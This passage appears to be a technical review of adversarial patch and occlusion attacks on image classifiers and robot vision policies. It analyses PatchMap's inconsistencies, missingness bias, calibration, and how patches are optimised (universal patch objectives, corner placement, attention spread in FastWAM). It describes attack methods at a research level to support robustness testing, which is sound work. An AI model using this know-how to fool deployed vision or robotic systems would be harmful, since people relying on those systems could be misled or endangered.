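The segmentation network adds its own errors. It was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, while ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Both include dogs and cars, but only ImageNet includes mushrooms, which the network may well treat as background. Kimhi and colleagues acknowledge that another segmentation network or training set could change the strength of the signal.

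Patch size affects success rates less on CLIP than on the other classifiers. When the "Plate" patch shrinks from 50 to 25 pixels at random positions, its success rate falls from 44% to 37% on CLIP, but from 39% to 19% on ResNet-50. The rate for "Guitar" on CLIP falls from 39% to 37%. This may be because CLIP scores many correct labels only slightly above the next-best label, so almost any disturbance can change its prediction. Measuring the logit margins on the clean images would test this.

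### Discrepancies in PatchMap

PatchMap's dataset description refers to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ten textures, but the table comparing it with other datasets lists 2,000 images and two textures. The number of forward passes supports the smaller design. With a stride of 2, a patch fits inside the frame at 7,744, 10,000 or 11,664 positions, depending on its size. Across the three sizes, 2,000 images and two textures would take about 118 million passes, close to the 110 million that Kimhi and colleagues report. Using 50,000 images and ten textures would take about 14.7 billion.

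Their headline figure of 150 million passes comes from the full grid of 12,544 positions, including those where part of the patch would fall outside the image. The formula for the graded measure also divides by the full grid. If the calculation follows the formula, a 50-pixel patch that works everywhere it fits scores 62%, because the remaining positions count as failures. The maximum is 80% for 25 pixels and 93% for 10 pixels. Curves for different sizes would then not be comparable at high values of q, where the larger patches would look weaker than they are.

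The two tables of confidence drops contradict each other. For the 50-pixel "Plate" texture on ResNet-50, one table gives a mean drop of 0.62 at the worst position, while the comparison of placement rules gives 0.63 at a random position and 0.69 at the guided one. No position can produce a larger drop than the worst one, so the tables can't be reporting the same quantity measured on the same images. The 25-pixel drops could be consistent, at 0.38 for a random position and 0.60 for the worst. Until the discrepancy is explained, subtracting a value in one table from a value in the other isn't meaningful.

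The success rates of 84% and 94% for the 50-pixel patches raise a smaller doubt because they are identical to those from the 50-image trial. In so small a sample, chance alone would usually move each rate by several points. The match may be a coincidence, or the trial's results may have ended up in the main table, in which case the 50-pixel row would be based on far fewer images than the rows below it.

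Kimhi and colleagues overstate the area of the 10-pixel patch, which makes their result look weaker than it is. They report that guided 10-pixel patches succeeded on 27% of images for ResNet-18, compared with 18% for random placement. That gain of 9 percentage points is larger than any in the table, but the side lengths they list for the relevant graph are 5, 15, 25 and 50 pixels, which do not include 10.

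### What shrinking a texture mixes together

Despite these discrepancies, the worst position does far more harm than a random one. The design limits conclusions about size, because Kimhi and colleagues took textures optimised at 50 pixels and shrank them to 25 and 10. Shrinking removes fine detail, so the smaller patches differ from the larger ones in content as well as area. Patches optimised at 10 pixels might do more harm, which would make the effect of size even smaller.

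The sweep also did not include a grey square. When the "Guitar" patch covers a dog's head and the confidence falls, the patch has both hidden the head and added something that resembles a guitar. Kimhi and colleagues suspect that the added object sometimes causes the whole drop, because in some areas a patch on the photographed object has no more effect than a patch beside it. Sweeping a grey square over the same images would help to test this. If "Guitar" lowered the confidence by 0.52 at a position and grey lowered it by 0.50, covering the object would account for most of the drop. If grey lowered it by only 0.05, the patch's texture would account for most of it.

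Gijzen and colleagues compared grey and textured fills on their car photographs, using the same masks for both. They drew attention maps, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's output. With grey fills, attention stayed fairly stable on the visible parts of the car, but with foliage and rubble it often shifted towards the covered region. This supports the idea that a texture adds evidence of its own, although the maps are only a few examples and the researchers did not search for the worst mask position.

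### Patches optimised at each size

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) avoid the shrinking problem in a set of comparison runs for their attack, *STROKE*. They ran the random-search attack of Croce and colleagues on four ImageNet networks, with one square patch that covered either 1% or 2% of the image. On a 224-pixel image, these patches have sides of about 22 and 32 pixels. The random-search attack looks for new content and a new position at each size, with up to 10,000 queries per image.

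| Network | Type | Success at 1% | Success at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 83.3% | 92.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | convolutional | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 82.1% | 94.3% |
| DeiT-B | transformer | 83.1% | 95.6% |

Doubling the patch area more than halves the share of images on which the attack fails for every network, from 17% to 4% on DeiT-B, for example. The attack's success rate is already high at the smaller size, however, and the two types of network hardly differ. The search can miss successful attacks, so the true success rates may be higher at both sizes.

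The rates for ResNet-50 are close to those in PatchMap, where the 25-pixel "Guitar" patch, covering 1.25% of the image, succeeded on 82% of images. A sweep at that size with a stride of 2 also takes 10,000 forward passes per image. On these figures, trying a ready-made texture at every second pixel works about as well as using the same number of queries to search for content and position together. The comparison is loose because the images differ and the ready-made texture had to be optimised beforehand.

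### Plain patches at searched positions

Yang and colleagues come closer to a worst-case test of plain occlusion by searching for where to place grey rectangles, although their search also varies the covered area. On 1,000 images, three rectangles per image reduced the accuracy of every ordinary network tested to zero. The rectangles had to cover an average of 5.35% of the image for MobileNet-V2, 6.87% for DenseNet-121 and 7.88% for ResNeXt50, with ResNet-50 in the same range.

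These averages show that a plain fill at well-chosen positions is enough to defeat these networks, without any texture. They don't show how many images would fail at 1% or 2% coverage. They also don't show that every image would fail at 10%, because the grey fill is fixed and a larger grey area may do less harm.

Gupta and colleagues extended plain occlusion with their own attack, which draws thin bars, 24 pixels long and 2 wide, at any position and angle. It adds bars one at a time, keeping the best of 25 random proposals for each, until the covered area reaches a threshold. It then tries to replace the existing bars with better ones. With plain white bars and a nominal coverage of 2%, the attack succeeded on 95.2% of images for ResNet-50 and 91.4% for ViT-B/16. When it could choose any colour for each bar, those rates rose to 98.4% and 95.2%.

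At 2% coverage, an attacker can fit about 21 such bars without overlap and reach many parts of an object at once, which gives far more freedom than one square. In a test of different shapes, this freedom helped on ResNet-50, where coloured bars of 18 by 2 pixels succeeded on 99.4% of images and squares of 6 by 6 pixels on 93.0%, although each covers 36 pixels. On ViT-B/16 the two shapes did almost equally well, at 96.8% and 96.0%.

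The 2% coverage is nominal because it is an average over all the images. The attack stops adding bars when this average reaches 2%, and images on which it succeeded early with only a few bars lower the average, so difficult images can have more than 2% of their area covered. A strict limit for each image would probably give lower success rates.

More coverage didn't always help the attack. On ViT-B/16, with a limit of 5,000 queries, the coloured bars succeeded on 95.2% of images at a nominal coverage of 1% and 93.4% at 2%. The bars were one pixel wide at 1% and two pixels wide at 2%, so the larger setting did not contain the smaller one. The gap is 9 images out of 500 and may be due to chance.

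### Random and worst positions across architectures

Transformers can look much safer than convolutional networks when a test doesn't search for the worst position. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) describes a test that divides each image into 196 cells and removes some of them at random. With half of the image removed, ResNet-50 labelled 0.1% of images correctly, while DeiT-small, a transformer of similar size, labelled 70% correctly. Transformers had a similar advantage whether the removed cells were salient or non-salient.

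Most of that advantage disappears when an attacker searches for the most damaging occlusion. Using freely coloured bars covering a nominal 2% of the image, the attack of Gupta and colleagues succeeded on 99.8% of images for DeiT-B, a larger version of the same transformer, 98.4% for Swin-B, another transformer, and 99.6% for ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network. The attacker covers far less of the image than the random test does, but chooses where to place the bars. A ranking of networks by their accuracy under random occlusion can therefore be a poor guide to their worst case.

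The effect of adversarial training also reverses when the search adapts to the network. In PatchMap, "Plate" and "Guitar" succeed less often on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one. The difference is large at 25 pixels, where "Plate" at random positions succeeds 11% of the time, compared with 19% on the ordinary network. Gupta and colleagues' coloured bars, which were adapted to each network, succeeded on every image for two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, after an average of 381 and 243 queries, compared with 796 for the ordinary version. Yang and colleagues used rectangles of freely chosen colour to reduce the accuracy of a ResNet-152 defended against small pixel changes from 61.6% to zero. The rectangles covered 0.48% of the image on average, about a tenth of what the ordinary networks needed. A likely explanation is that PatchMap's textures were optimised against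 other networks and transfer poorly to one trained differently.

The colour of a plain patch can also change which network looks weaker. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, drew stripes across 80 ImageNet photographs in black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. The older convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet and VGG, did worst with black stripes. Most of the transformers did worst with scene colours, as did people, who matched objects correctly in 85.5% of trials with scene-coloured stripes and 87.4% with black ones. The study was small and did not test for the worst position, since the stripes stayed in the same place for all three colours. But a sweep with a single neutral colour may come closer to the worst plain occlusion for a ResNet than for a transformer, so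 a tester comparing the two should repeat it with colours taken from each image.

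## When does a fall in confidence show a fault in the classifier?

A patch that hides a dog's face removes evidence that the picture shows a dog, so a good classifier's confidence should fall. A test that treats every fall in confidence as a failure therefore counts some correct responses as faults.

In a simple example, an image belongs to one of two equally likely classes, and two of its regions, A and B, provide independent evidence about which. The content of A is nine times as likely in the correct class as in the other, and the content of B is equally likely in both. An ideal observer, who weighs the visible evidence exactly as probability theory requires, multiplies these ratios and gets odds of 9 × 1 = 9 to 1, a confidence of 0.90 in the correct class. If a patch unrelated to the class covers A, only B remains, so the odds fall to 1 to 1 and the confidence to 0.50. If the patch covers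 B instead, the confidence stays at 0.90.

Now compare four classifiers that all start at 0.90:

| Region covered | Ideal confidence | Classifier's confidence | Drop | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | none |
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.30 too low |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 too low |
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 too high |

A 0.40 drop in confidence is correct when the patch covers evidence needed to identify the object, but a serious fault when it covers an irrelevant part of the image. A classifier that stays just as confident when the needed evidence is hidden is overconfident, yet it would get a perfect score in an occlusion test that counts every drop as a fault.

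In general, let q be the confidence that the visible pixels support. The drop then splits into two parts:

p(x) − p(x') = [p(x) − q] + [q − p(x')]

If the clean confidence p(x) was right, the first bracket is the effect of losing evidence and the second is the classifier's error, so a drop shows a fault only to the extent that p(x') is below q.

Even a change of label can be the correct response to covering part of an image. If A favours the original label by 9 to 1 and B favours the rival by 3 to 1, the whole image gives odds of 9 to 3, or a confidence of 0.75 in the original label. Covering A leaves odds of 1 to 3, so an ideal observer's confidence in that label falls to 0.25 and it switches to the rival. Zeiler and Fergus's Pomeranian with the tennis ball may be an example.

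### Keeping the evidence visible

Nobody can calculate q for a photograph, so researchers try to design tests that keep it high. Rao and colleagues kept patches out of the centre of their 32-pixel images, which helps, but this rule protects only a tenth of the area. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020) note in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* that most images in the CIFAR collections, one of which Rao's team used, contain a single object that fills the frame. An 8-pixel patch near the border can therefore hide a dog's ears or a ship's bow. The rule makes it likely, but not certain, that the visible pixels are enough to identify the class.

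Limiting the patch's area gives less protection. A small patch over the first digit of a speed-limit sign can make 30 and 80 indistinguishable. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* estimates that the features that networks need for reliable recognition span at most 4–5% of the image, even in a dataset with little texture. A patch of that size could completely hide one of these features.

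The most direct check is to show people the patched images. If they can still name the object, the visible pixels support the correct label and the classifier should have found it. The test has to use the patch positions at which the classifier fails, because an object that is easy to recognise under most patches may be unrecognisable under the worst one. If people can't name the object, the result is less clear, since networks recognise some fragments that people don't.

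### How much of the image does a classifier need?

Other researchers hide everything except one region of an image and test how small that region can be while still being enough for recognition. In a patch test, any patch that leaves such a region visible also leaves enough evidence.

Fonaryov and Lindenbaum trained 16 networks to sort greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. Each network used a different size of visible square, from 32 pixels wide down to 2. A network scores every square of its size for every class, takes the highest score for each class and converts these scores to confidences with softmax. The network that used squares of 12 by 12 pixels, about 14% of the image, reached at least 50% accuracy in every class.

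Across 5,000 test images, each image's largest drop in confidence between one size and the next averaged 0.62. It exceeded 0.5 in 3,492 images, or 70%. A steady decline from 1.0 to 0.1 over the 15 steps would have given drops of 0.06. Some of the sharpness may come from using separate networks, since two networks with similar accuracy can disagree about an individual image.

Average accuracy still fell smoothly because the critical patch size differed between images. If ten images each drop from 0.9 to 0.1 at a different size, their average falls by only 0.08 at each step. A smooth accuracy curve for a dataset can therefore hide an abrupt failure on almost every image.

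People also fail abruptly. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (2016), Ullman and colleagues showed participants pictures of objects, cropping them or reducing their resolution in steps of 20%. They looked for minimal images, which at least half of the participants could recognise, but for which no further reduced version met that standard. The recognition gap is the share of people who recognise the minimal image minus the share who recognise a reduced version. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the average gap as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the machine vision algorithms that Ullman's team tested on the same crops.

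Ullman's team concluded that people use features and processes that the algorithms lack. But the crops were minimal for people, and there was no reason to expect a network to fail at exactly the same point. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a network, BagNet-33, choosing the crops. BagNet-33 classifies an image from pieces of 33 by 33 pixels, and its average gap on Ullman's original images was 0.99.

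| Tested on the crops | Crops chosen by | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 0.71 |
| Ullman and colleagues' algorithms | People | 0.14 |
| Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's networks | People (two images) | 0.11 |
| Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's networks | The same networks | 0.64 |
| BagNet-33 | BagNet-33 | 0.99 |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because human gaps are differences in the share of people, while machine gaps are usually differences in one network's confidence. But people and networks both fail abruptly on crops at their own limit, and the networks show only small gaps on crops at the human limit. A sharp drop therefore does not by itself show a fault, since removing a fifth of a tiny crop may remove the one detail that identified the object.

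This excuse is much weaker when the visible region is large and the change is tiny. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, classified every square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They then checked whether moving the region by one pixel, or shrinking its sides by two, made a right result wrong or a wrong result right. A result counted as right if the correct label was among the network's top five.

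On a ResNet, at least one of the possible shrinks changed the result for almost 2% of regions when the region's side was 80% of the image's shorter side, and for almost 8% when it was 20%. Such a shrink removes 1.3% of the pixels from a region 300 pixels wide. Changes from wrong to right were about as common as changes from right to wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues found frequent sharp drops in confidence as well as changed results. A result can change with little loss of confidence if the correct label was barely in the top five. People recognised the two versions at similar rates, so the strip of pixels at the edge can't have held most of the evidence. The sharp drops are therefore faults by the ideal observer's standard. The test crops the image and adds no fill, so a strange-looking patch can't have caused them.

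### Is a grey square neutral?

In an ordinary occlusion test, the patch itself may cause the drop in confidence. Few training photographs contain a perfectly uniform grey or black square, and the patch's edges may look like part of an object. A convolutional network cannot skip pixels, so it processes the patch as part of the scene.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of blacking out more and more 16-by-16-pixel cells in 10,000 ImageNet images. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which cells were black. With a random half of each image removed, the model's predictions across the dataset shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, a distortion the researchers call missingness bias.

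Loss of evidence can't explain most of this effect. The ResNet-50 changed its labels quickly even when the least salient cells were covered first, and once a quarter of the image was black, its new labels had little to do with the picture. With a vision transformer, ViT-S, Jain and colleagues could delete the covered cells from the input sequence instead of painting them black. ViT-S then often kept its original label, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. Painting the cells black hurt ViT-S more than deleting them, but less than it hurt the ResNet-50.

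Filling the covered cells with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring the cells reduced the bias but left some of the evidence in place. Even when Jain's team blurred the whole image, they could still roughly make out what it showed. A blurred patch can therefore lower confidence less simply because it hides less.

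Inpainting, in which a second model fills the gap with plausible content, can restore the evidence that the tester wanted to remove. For example, a model that sees a dog's body may paint in a new dog's face. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, warn that such methods can introduce artefacts, but in their own image tests they used the average colour as the replacement fill.

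Their study found the same bias in medical images. A vision transformer correctly identified a brain tumour in a scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" after they blacked out regions that didn't contain the tumour. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on clean images:

bias = Σ_k m_k · ln(m_k / c_k)

Here m_k is the share of masked images given label k, and c_k is the share of clean images given that label. If a classifier labels half of the clean scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. The bias depends only on these shares, so a classifier that guessed "healthy" for a random half of the masked scans would have a bias of zero.

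Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the network. They multiplied its logits by a matrix and added a constant for each class, choosing both so that the corrected logits for a masked image predicted the network's label for the clean image. This correction often worked better than retraining the whole network on masked images. They take its success as evidence that the bias is superficial, but acknowledge that other kinds of model may be harder to correct.

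How much missingness bias matters depends on the purpose of the test. It is a serious problem for anyone who uses occlusion to find out which regions a classifier relies on, because the drop in confidence may come from the square itself rather than from what it hides. A tester can check for this by moving the square to an unimportant part of the background. If confidence falls about as much there, the tester can learn little about the object from the map of drops.

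The bias is part of what a robustness test should detect. A black square is not evidence for "crossword puzzle", and a classifier that treats it as evidence has made a mistake, whatever the square hides. However, the result applies only to the fills tested, and a weakness to uniform black may not extend to mud or leaves. Jain's team also found less bias with very large cells, so results from many scattered cells probably overstate the effect of one large rectangle.

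### Can softmax confidence be trusted?

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.90 are correct. If a classifier isn't calibrated, a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 needn't mean that the label is less likely to be correct.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, measured calibration on ImageNet after replacing parts of the images with zeros or a blur. Their error measure is zero for a perfectly calibrated network and 0.31 for a two-class network that always reports 0.90 confidence but is right 60% of the time. The table gives the highest error found at any masked share of the image.

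| Network | Blur | Zeros | Zeros, one temperature | Zeros, temperature by masked share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.416 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.071 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.037 | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.055 | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number, T, chosen on clean images. With two classes and a logit margin of 2.2, a T of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.75. On masked images, this correction helped three of the networks but made the ViT worse. Decker and colleagues therefore chose a separate T for each range of masked shares, which greatly reduced the error for all four networks.

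Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. This doesn't change the order of the logits, so the predicted labels and the attack success rate stay the same. Temperature scaling also can't remove missingness bias as Sridhar's team measure it, because their measure depends only on labels.

Poor calibration can also hide a fault. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found that small, uninformative regions sometimes received high confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the correct class usually scores 15 on an informative region. If it scores only 2 on an uninformative region and its only rival scores −1, the confidence is still 0.95. High confidence after occlusion therefore doesn't prove that the classifier has found good evidence in the visible pixels.

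With more than two classes, the label may not be closest to changing at the position with the lowest confidence. Suppose the correct class leads a single rival by a logit margin of 0.2 at one position, with all other classes far behind, and leads ten rivals by a margin of 2 each at another. Confidence is lower at the second position, even though the label is closer to changing at the first.

| Position | Smallest logit margin | Confidence | Confidence with T = 0.5 |
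|---|---|---|---|
| One close rival | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Ten distant rivals | 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

The second position has the lower confidence, but changing its label would take a much larger disturbance. Halving the temperature reverses which position has the lower confidence. The smallest logit margin identifies the position nearest to a label change at any temperature. Margins are still hard to compare between networks, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles its margins without changing any label.

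Counting label changes avoids the calibration problem. A tester who also wants to report confidence can recalibrate for the patch's size, but the worst-case confidence still won't be a probability of being right, because calibration describes averages over many images and the search picks the worst position for each one. The tester has to count the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly at those positions.

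## How does an adversarial patch differ from a plain occlusion?

A grey square over a dog's face lowers confidence mainly by removing evidence for "dog", which lowers the logit for that class. An adversarial patch can do the same, but its content can also add evidence for another class and raise that class's logit. Because softmax compares the logits, either change lowers the confidence in "dog".

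In a hypothetical classifier with three classes, a grey square over a dog's face lowers the dog logit from 6 to 2, while an adversarial patch raises the toaster logit from 1 to 10 wherever it is in the image.

| Patch | Dog logit | Cat logit | Toaster logit | Confidence in dog | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 | dog (0.95) |
| Grey, over the face | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.24 | cat (0.67) |
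| Adversarial, on the background | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0.02 | toaster (0.98) |
| Adversarial, over the face | 2 | 3 | 10 | 0.0003 | toaster (0.999) |

The grey square produces a low-confidence mistake, because "cat" ranks first only because the other classes score even lower. A high-confidence mistake usually needs evidence for the wrong class, which can come from the patch or from the rest of the picture, like the tennis ball beside the Pomeranian in Zeiler and Fergus's example.

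This distinction is not sharp in real networks. Jain and colleagues found that a plain black cell can count as evidence for "crossword puzzle". A patch can also lower the correct class's logit without covering the object, because a network's layers combine information from different parts of the image.

Comparing optimised and unoptimised content of the same size shows how much the optimisation contributes. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, on a model that controls a robot rather than an image classifier. Their attack success rate was 23.5% with no patch, presumably because the robot sometimes fails without an attack. It rose to 39.5% with an ordinary-looking picture in view and to 100% with pictures optimised using the model's gradients, so most of the increase came from the optimisation.

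### One patch for many images

The attacks described so far mostly fit a patch to one image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wanted a sticker that an attacker could print once and use in any scene. They looked for the patch that does best on average over many images and placements:

ẑ = argmax_z E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(z, x, l, t)) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
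| z | the content of the patch, and ẑ the best content |
| ŷ | the target class, which the attacker picks in advance, such as "toaster" |
| x, X | an image, and the set of training images it comes from |
| t, T | a change of scale or rotation, and the distribution it comes from |
| l, L | a position, and the distribution it comes from |
| A(z, x, l, t) | image x after the attacker transforms the patch by t and pastes it at l |
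| Pr | the softmax probability of the target class |
| E | the average over random images, transformations and positions |

In each training step, the attacker draws an image, a position, a scale and a rotation, pastes the patch, and adjusts its pixel values to raise the target's log probability. The logarithm gives a large weight to images where the patch fails, so raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 in one image improves the objective as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90 in another.

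An attack on a single image keeps x, l and t fixed and drops the average. On any measure of success, patches tailored to each case do at least as well on average as the best universal patch, because the attacker could reuse the universal patch in every case. The success rate of a universal patch is therefore a lower bound on what tailored patches could achieve. Because the universal patch's objective averages over positions, it favours content that works in almost any position over content that is highly effective in only one.

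A universal patch also has to be larger. Brown and colleagues cite an attack by Su and colleagues that fooled a network on most images by changing one pixel of a 32×32-pixel image, about 0.1% of its area. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) later estimated in *LaVAN* that Brown and colleagues' patches needed to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases.

Brown's team tested each patch size on 400 random images, placing the patches at random positions. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the optimised toaster patches. In a physical demonstration, the network VGG16 classified a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When a printed sticker was placed on the table, it classified the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The sticker was a printed copy of a patch trained on five networks, including VGG16.

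They argue that ImageNet photographs may show several things but have only one correct label, so a network learns to pick out the most salient item. The patch then determines the prediction because it is more salient than any real object.

An adversarial patch can have a very high measured success rate because of how the test images were chosen. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) reports 0% accuracy for an undefended Inception v3 network against a toaster patch covering about 10% of the image. The test used 1,000 patched images that the network had already misclassified as "toaster" with at least 90% confidence, so the accuracy could only be zero. This is a reasonable way to test a defence, but it doesn't measure how often the patch works.

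### Noise beside the object

Karmon's team tested how small a patch could be if it didn't have to work after being printed. They attacked Inception v3 with a 42-by-42-pixel patch, which covered 2% of a 299-by-299-pixel image. They put it near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object.

Karmon's team trained patches to maximise the target class's logit minus the original class's logit, which rewards both adding evidence for the target and weakening evidence for the original. They made some patches for a single image and position, and trained others on 100 images at random positions. In some tests the patch's pixels could also take values outside the range an image can hold, which the team compare to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye.

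The table gives the share of attempts that reached each result. The universal patches were all in the bottom right corner of images not used to train them.

| Patch | Pixel values | Target class at 0.90 or more | Target class on top | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image and position | unrestricted | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal | unrestricted | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal | valid | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

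The first row comes from 110 attempts, though the paper also gives the result as 75 out of 100. The last row is the most relevant to a patch test, because a real image cannot contain the unrestricted values. In that row, a small square in a fixed corner still changed the label on almost four in five images. Karmon and colleagues did not test a grey square in the same corner, but it would be unlikely to change as many labels, because it would hide so little of the object.

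Universal versions of the unrestricted patch made the classifier predict the target class about as often as tailored versions did, but they raised its confidence in that class to 0.90 only about half as often. The comparison is rough because the tailored patches had random target classes, while the universal patches targeted 14 chosen classes.

The patch's effect depended strongly on the target class. On images of bananas, the valid-pixel patch for "baseball" raised the average confidence in its target to 0.98, while the one for "volcano" reached 0.06. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a small patch can imitate a baseball's distinctive local texture more easily than a volcano, which a network recognises by its overall shape. Many of their patches looked like miniature versions of the target, with its fur or eyes, as expected if patches work by adding evidence for the target.

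### Why gradients can miss the patch

If the patch changes the classification by being salient, the network's gradients should be largest there. Karmon and colleagues tested this by adjusting all the pixels of patched images in small gradient steps, either towards the original class or away from the target class. They then found the 42-pixel square that changed most and checked whether it overlapped the patch.

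The square with the most active adjustments rarely overlapped the patch. With the adjustments summed within each square, the most active square overlapped a valid-pixel patch in about 5% of images and an unrestricted patch in less than 0.2%. With squares ranked by their largest single adjustment instead, the figure was below 1% for both. A square placed uniformly at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the gradients were a worse guide than chance in all but the first case.

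Karmon and colleagues take this as evidence against the salience explanation. But their test shares a weakness with Wu and colleagues' gradient shortlist, because gradients describe only the effects of tiny changes. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the toaster logit whenever a pixel's brightness exceeds 0.5, and the patch sets that pixel to 0.9. Changing the brightness slightly has no effect, so the gradient there is zero, although removing the patch would lower the logit by 10. The patch could therefore dominate the prediction even if the gradients are larger elsewhere in the image. The result does show that a gradient map can't be relied on to find an adversarial patch. Sweeping a grey square over the image makes a large change at each position, so it is more likely to expose the patch when the square covers it.

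### Content fitted to one position

Moving LaVAN's single-image patches by even one pixel made the network return to the original class with high confidence, much as Gu and colleagues later found with their own patches. Such a patch also failed to fool the network when moved to another image, unless a border of the original image was moved with it. The patch's effect seems to depend on both its content and the pixels around it.

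This fragility comes from how the patches are trained. Karmon and colleagues trained their universal patches at random positions, and these stayed effective almost everywhere. When they placed the unrestricted ones at every second pixel of 100 images, the target class reached a confidence of 0.90 at 83% of positions on average, and the network stopped predicting the original label at 97%.

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) separates the effects of content and position more clearly, though it attacks a robot policy, not a classifier. Its target is FastWAM, a model that turns camera images into robot movements. The outcome is the share of tasks the robot completes, so there is no correct class or confidence to measure.

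FastWAM processes its camera images with a publicly available encoder, a network that converts pixels into an internal representation. Lu's team optimised a square patch 81 pixels wide, about 6.5% of the input, to change the encoder's output as much as possible. They used six frames from one task and kept the patch in the upper left corner of one camera view. They tested it on 40 simulated tasks with 50 trials each. FastWAM completed 97.65% of trials without a patch.

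The table shows what happened at the other corners of the view. The random patches contained random pixel values.

| Patch | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.45% | 97.55% | 96.20% | 93.80% |
| Optimised for that corner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised for the upper left | 0% | 93.50% | 94.85% | 95.00% |

Outside the upper left corner, the original patch did little more harm than random pixels, and in the lower right it did slightly less. But all four corners were completely vulnerable to patch content made for those positions. A tester who only moved the original patch around would have wrongly concluded that three of the corners were safe.

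The patch worked on tasks that were not in its training data, but it did not work at new positions. Its training frames came from different moments while its position stayed fixed, so the optimisation did not favour content that would work elsewhere.

The effect of random pixels also depends on position. They reduced the success rate by about 16 percentage points in the upper left, compared with 0.1 in the upper right. A search with plain content would therefore have identified the upper left as the worst corner, although optimised content reduced the success rate to zero in all four corners.

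Lu's team traced how the patch affects parts of the view that it doesn't cover. The encoder contains an attention layer, which lets each part of the representation draw on the others. Before this layer, less than 1% of the change caused by the patch, measured by squared magnitude, lay outside the patch's area. That share rose to 71% after the layer and 79% in the final representation. For a random patch, the final share was 1.3%.

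They then reran the encoder with parts of the attention calculation reset to their values for the clean image, which greatly reduced the spread. The optimised patch therefore hides a corner of the scene and also disturbs how the encoder represents the rest. It would take a separate test to show whether classifier patches that don't cover the object work in the same way.

Patch size also mattered much more for optimised patches than for random ones. When the square patch widened from 58 to 63 pixels, or from 3.35% to 3.96% of the input, the success rate fell from 65.60% to 3.85% with optimised patches, but only from 90.80% to 89.25% with random ones. The extra area hid almost nothing important, but it gave the optimisation about 600 more pixels to work with. In PatchMap, much larger changes in size had little effect at the worst position, so a threshold this sharp may be particular to FastWAM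 or to the attack.

### Content fitted to certain networks

An attacker who can't inspect a network has to make the patch on other networks and hope that it transfers. The test set *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) contains ten patches made this way, including the "Plate" and "Guitar" textures in PatchMap, so a tester can skip the optimisation.

Each patch is a 50-pixel square with its own target class, such as a banana, a sock or a typewriter keyboard. Pintor's team optimised each one on 20 images and three older networks together: AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. In each of 5,000 rounds, they gave the patch random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and random shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre, then changed its pixels to lower the summed loss:

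min_z E_A [ Σ_m Σ_j L(x_j ⊕ Az, ŷ; θ_m) ]

Here A is a random rotation and shift, ⊕ pastes the patch onto training image x_j, θ_m is the set of weights of network m, and L is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. That loss is −log Pr(ŷ), so the formula is Brown and colleagues' objective with a sum over networks. Unlike theirs, it keeps the patch's size fixed.

When Pintor's team trained the textures, their limit on shifts kept a 50-pixel patch at least 19 pixels from the edge of a 224-pixel image, which left out about 39% of the positions where the patch would fit. For PatchMap, Kimhi and colleagues swept these textures over the whole frame, so the weaker results near the edges may partly reflect the training.

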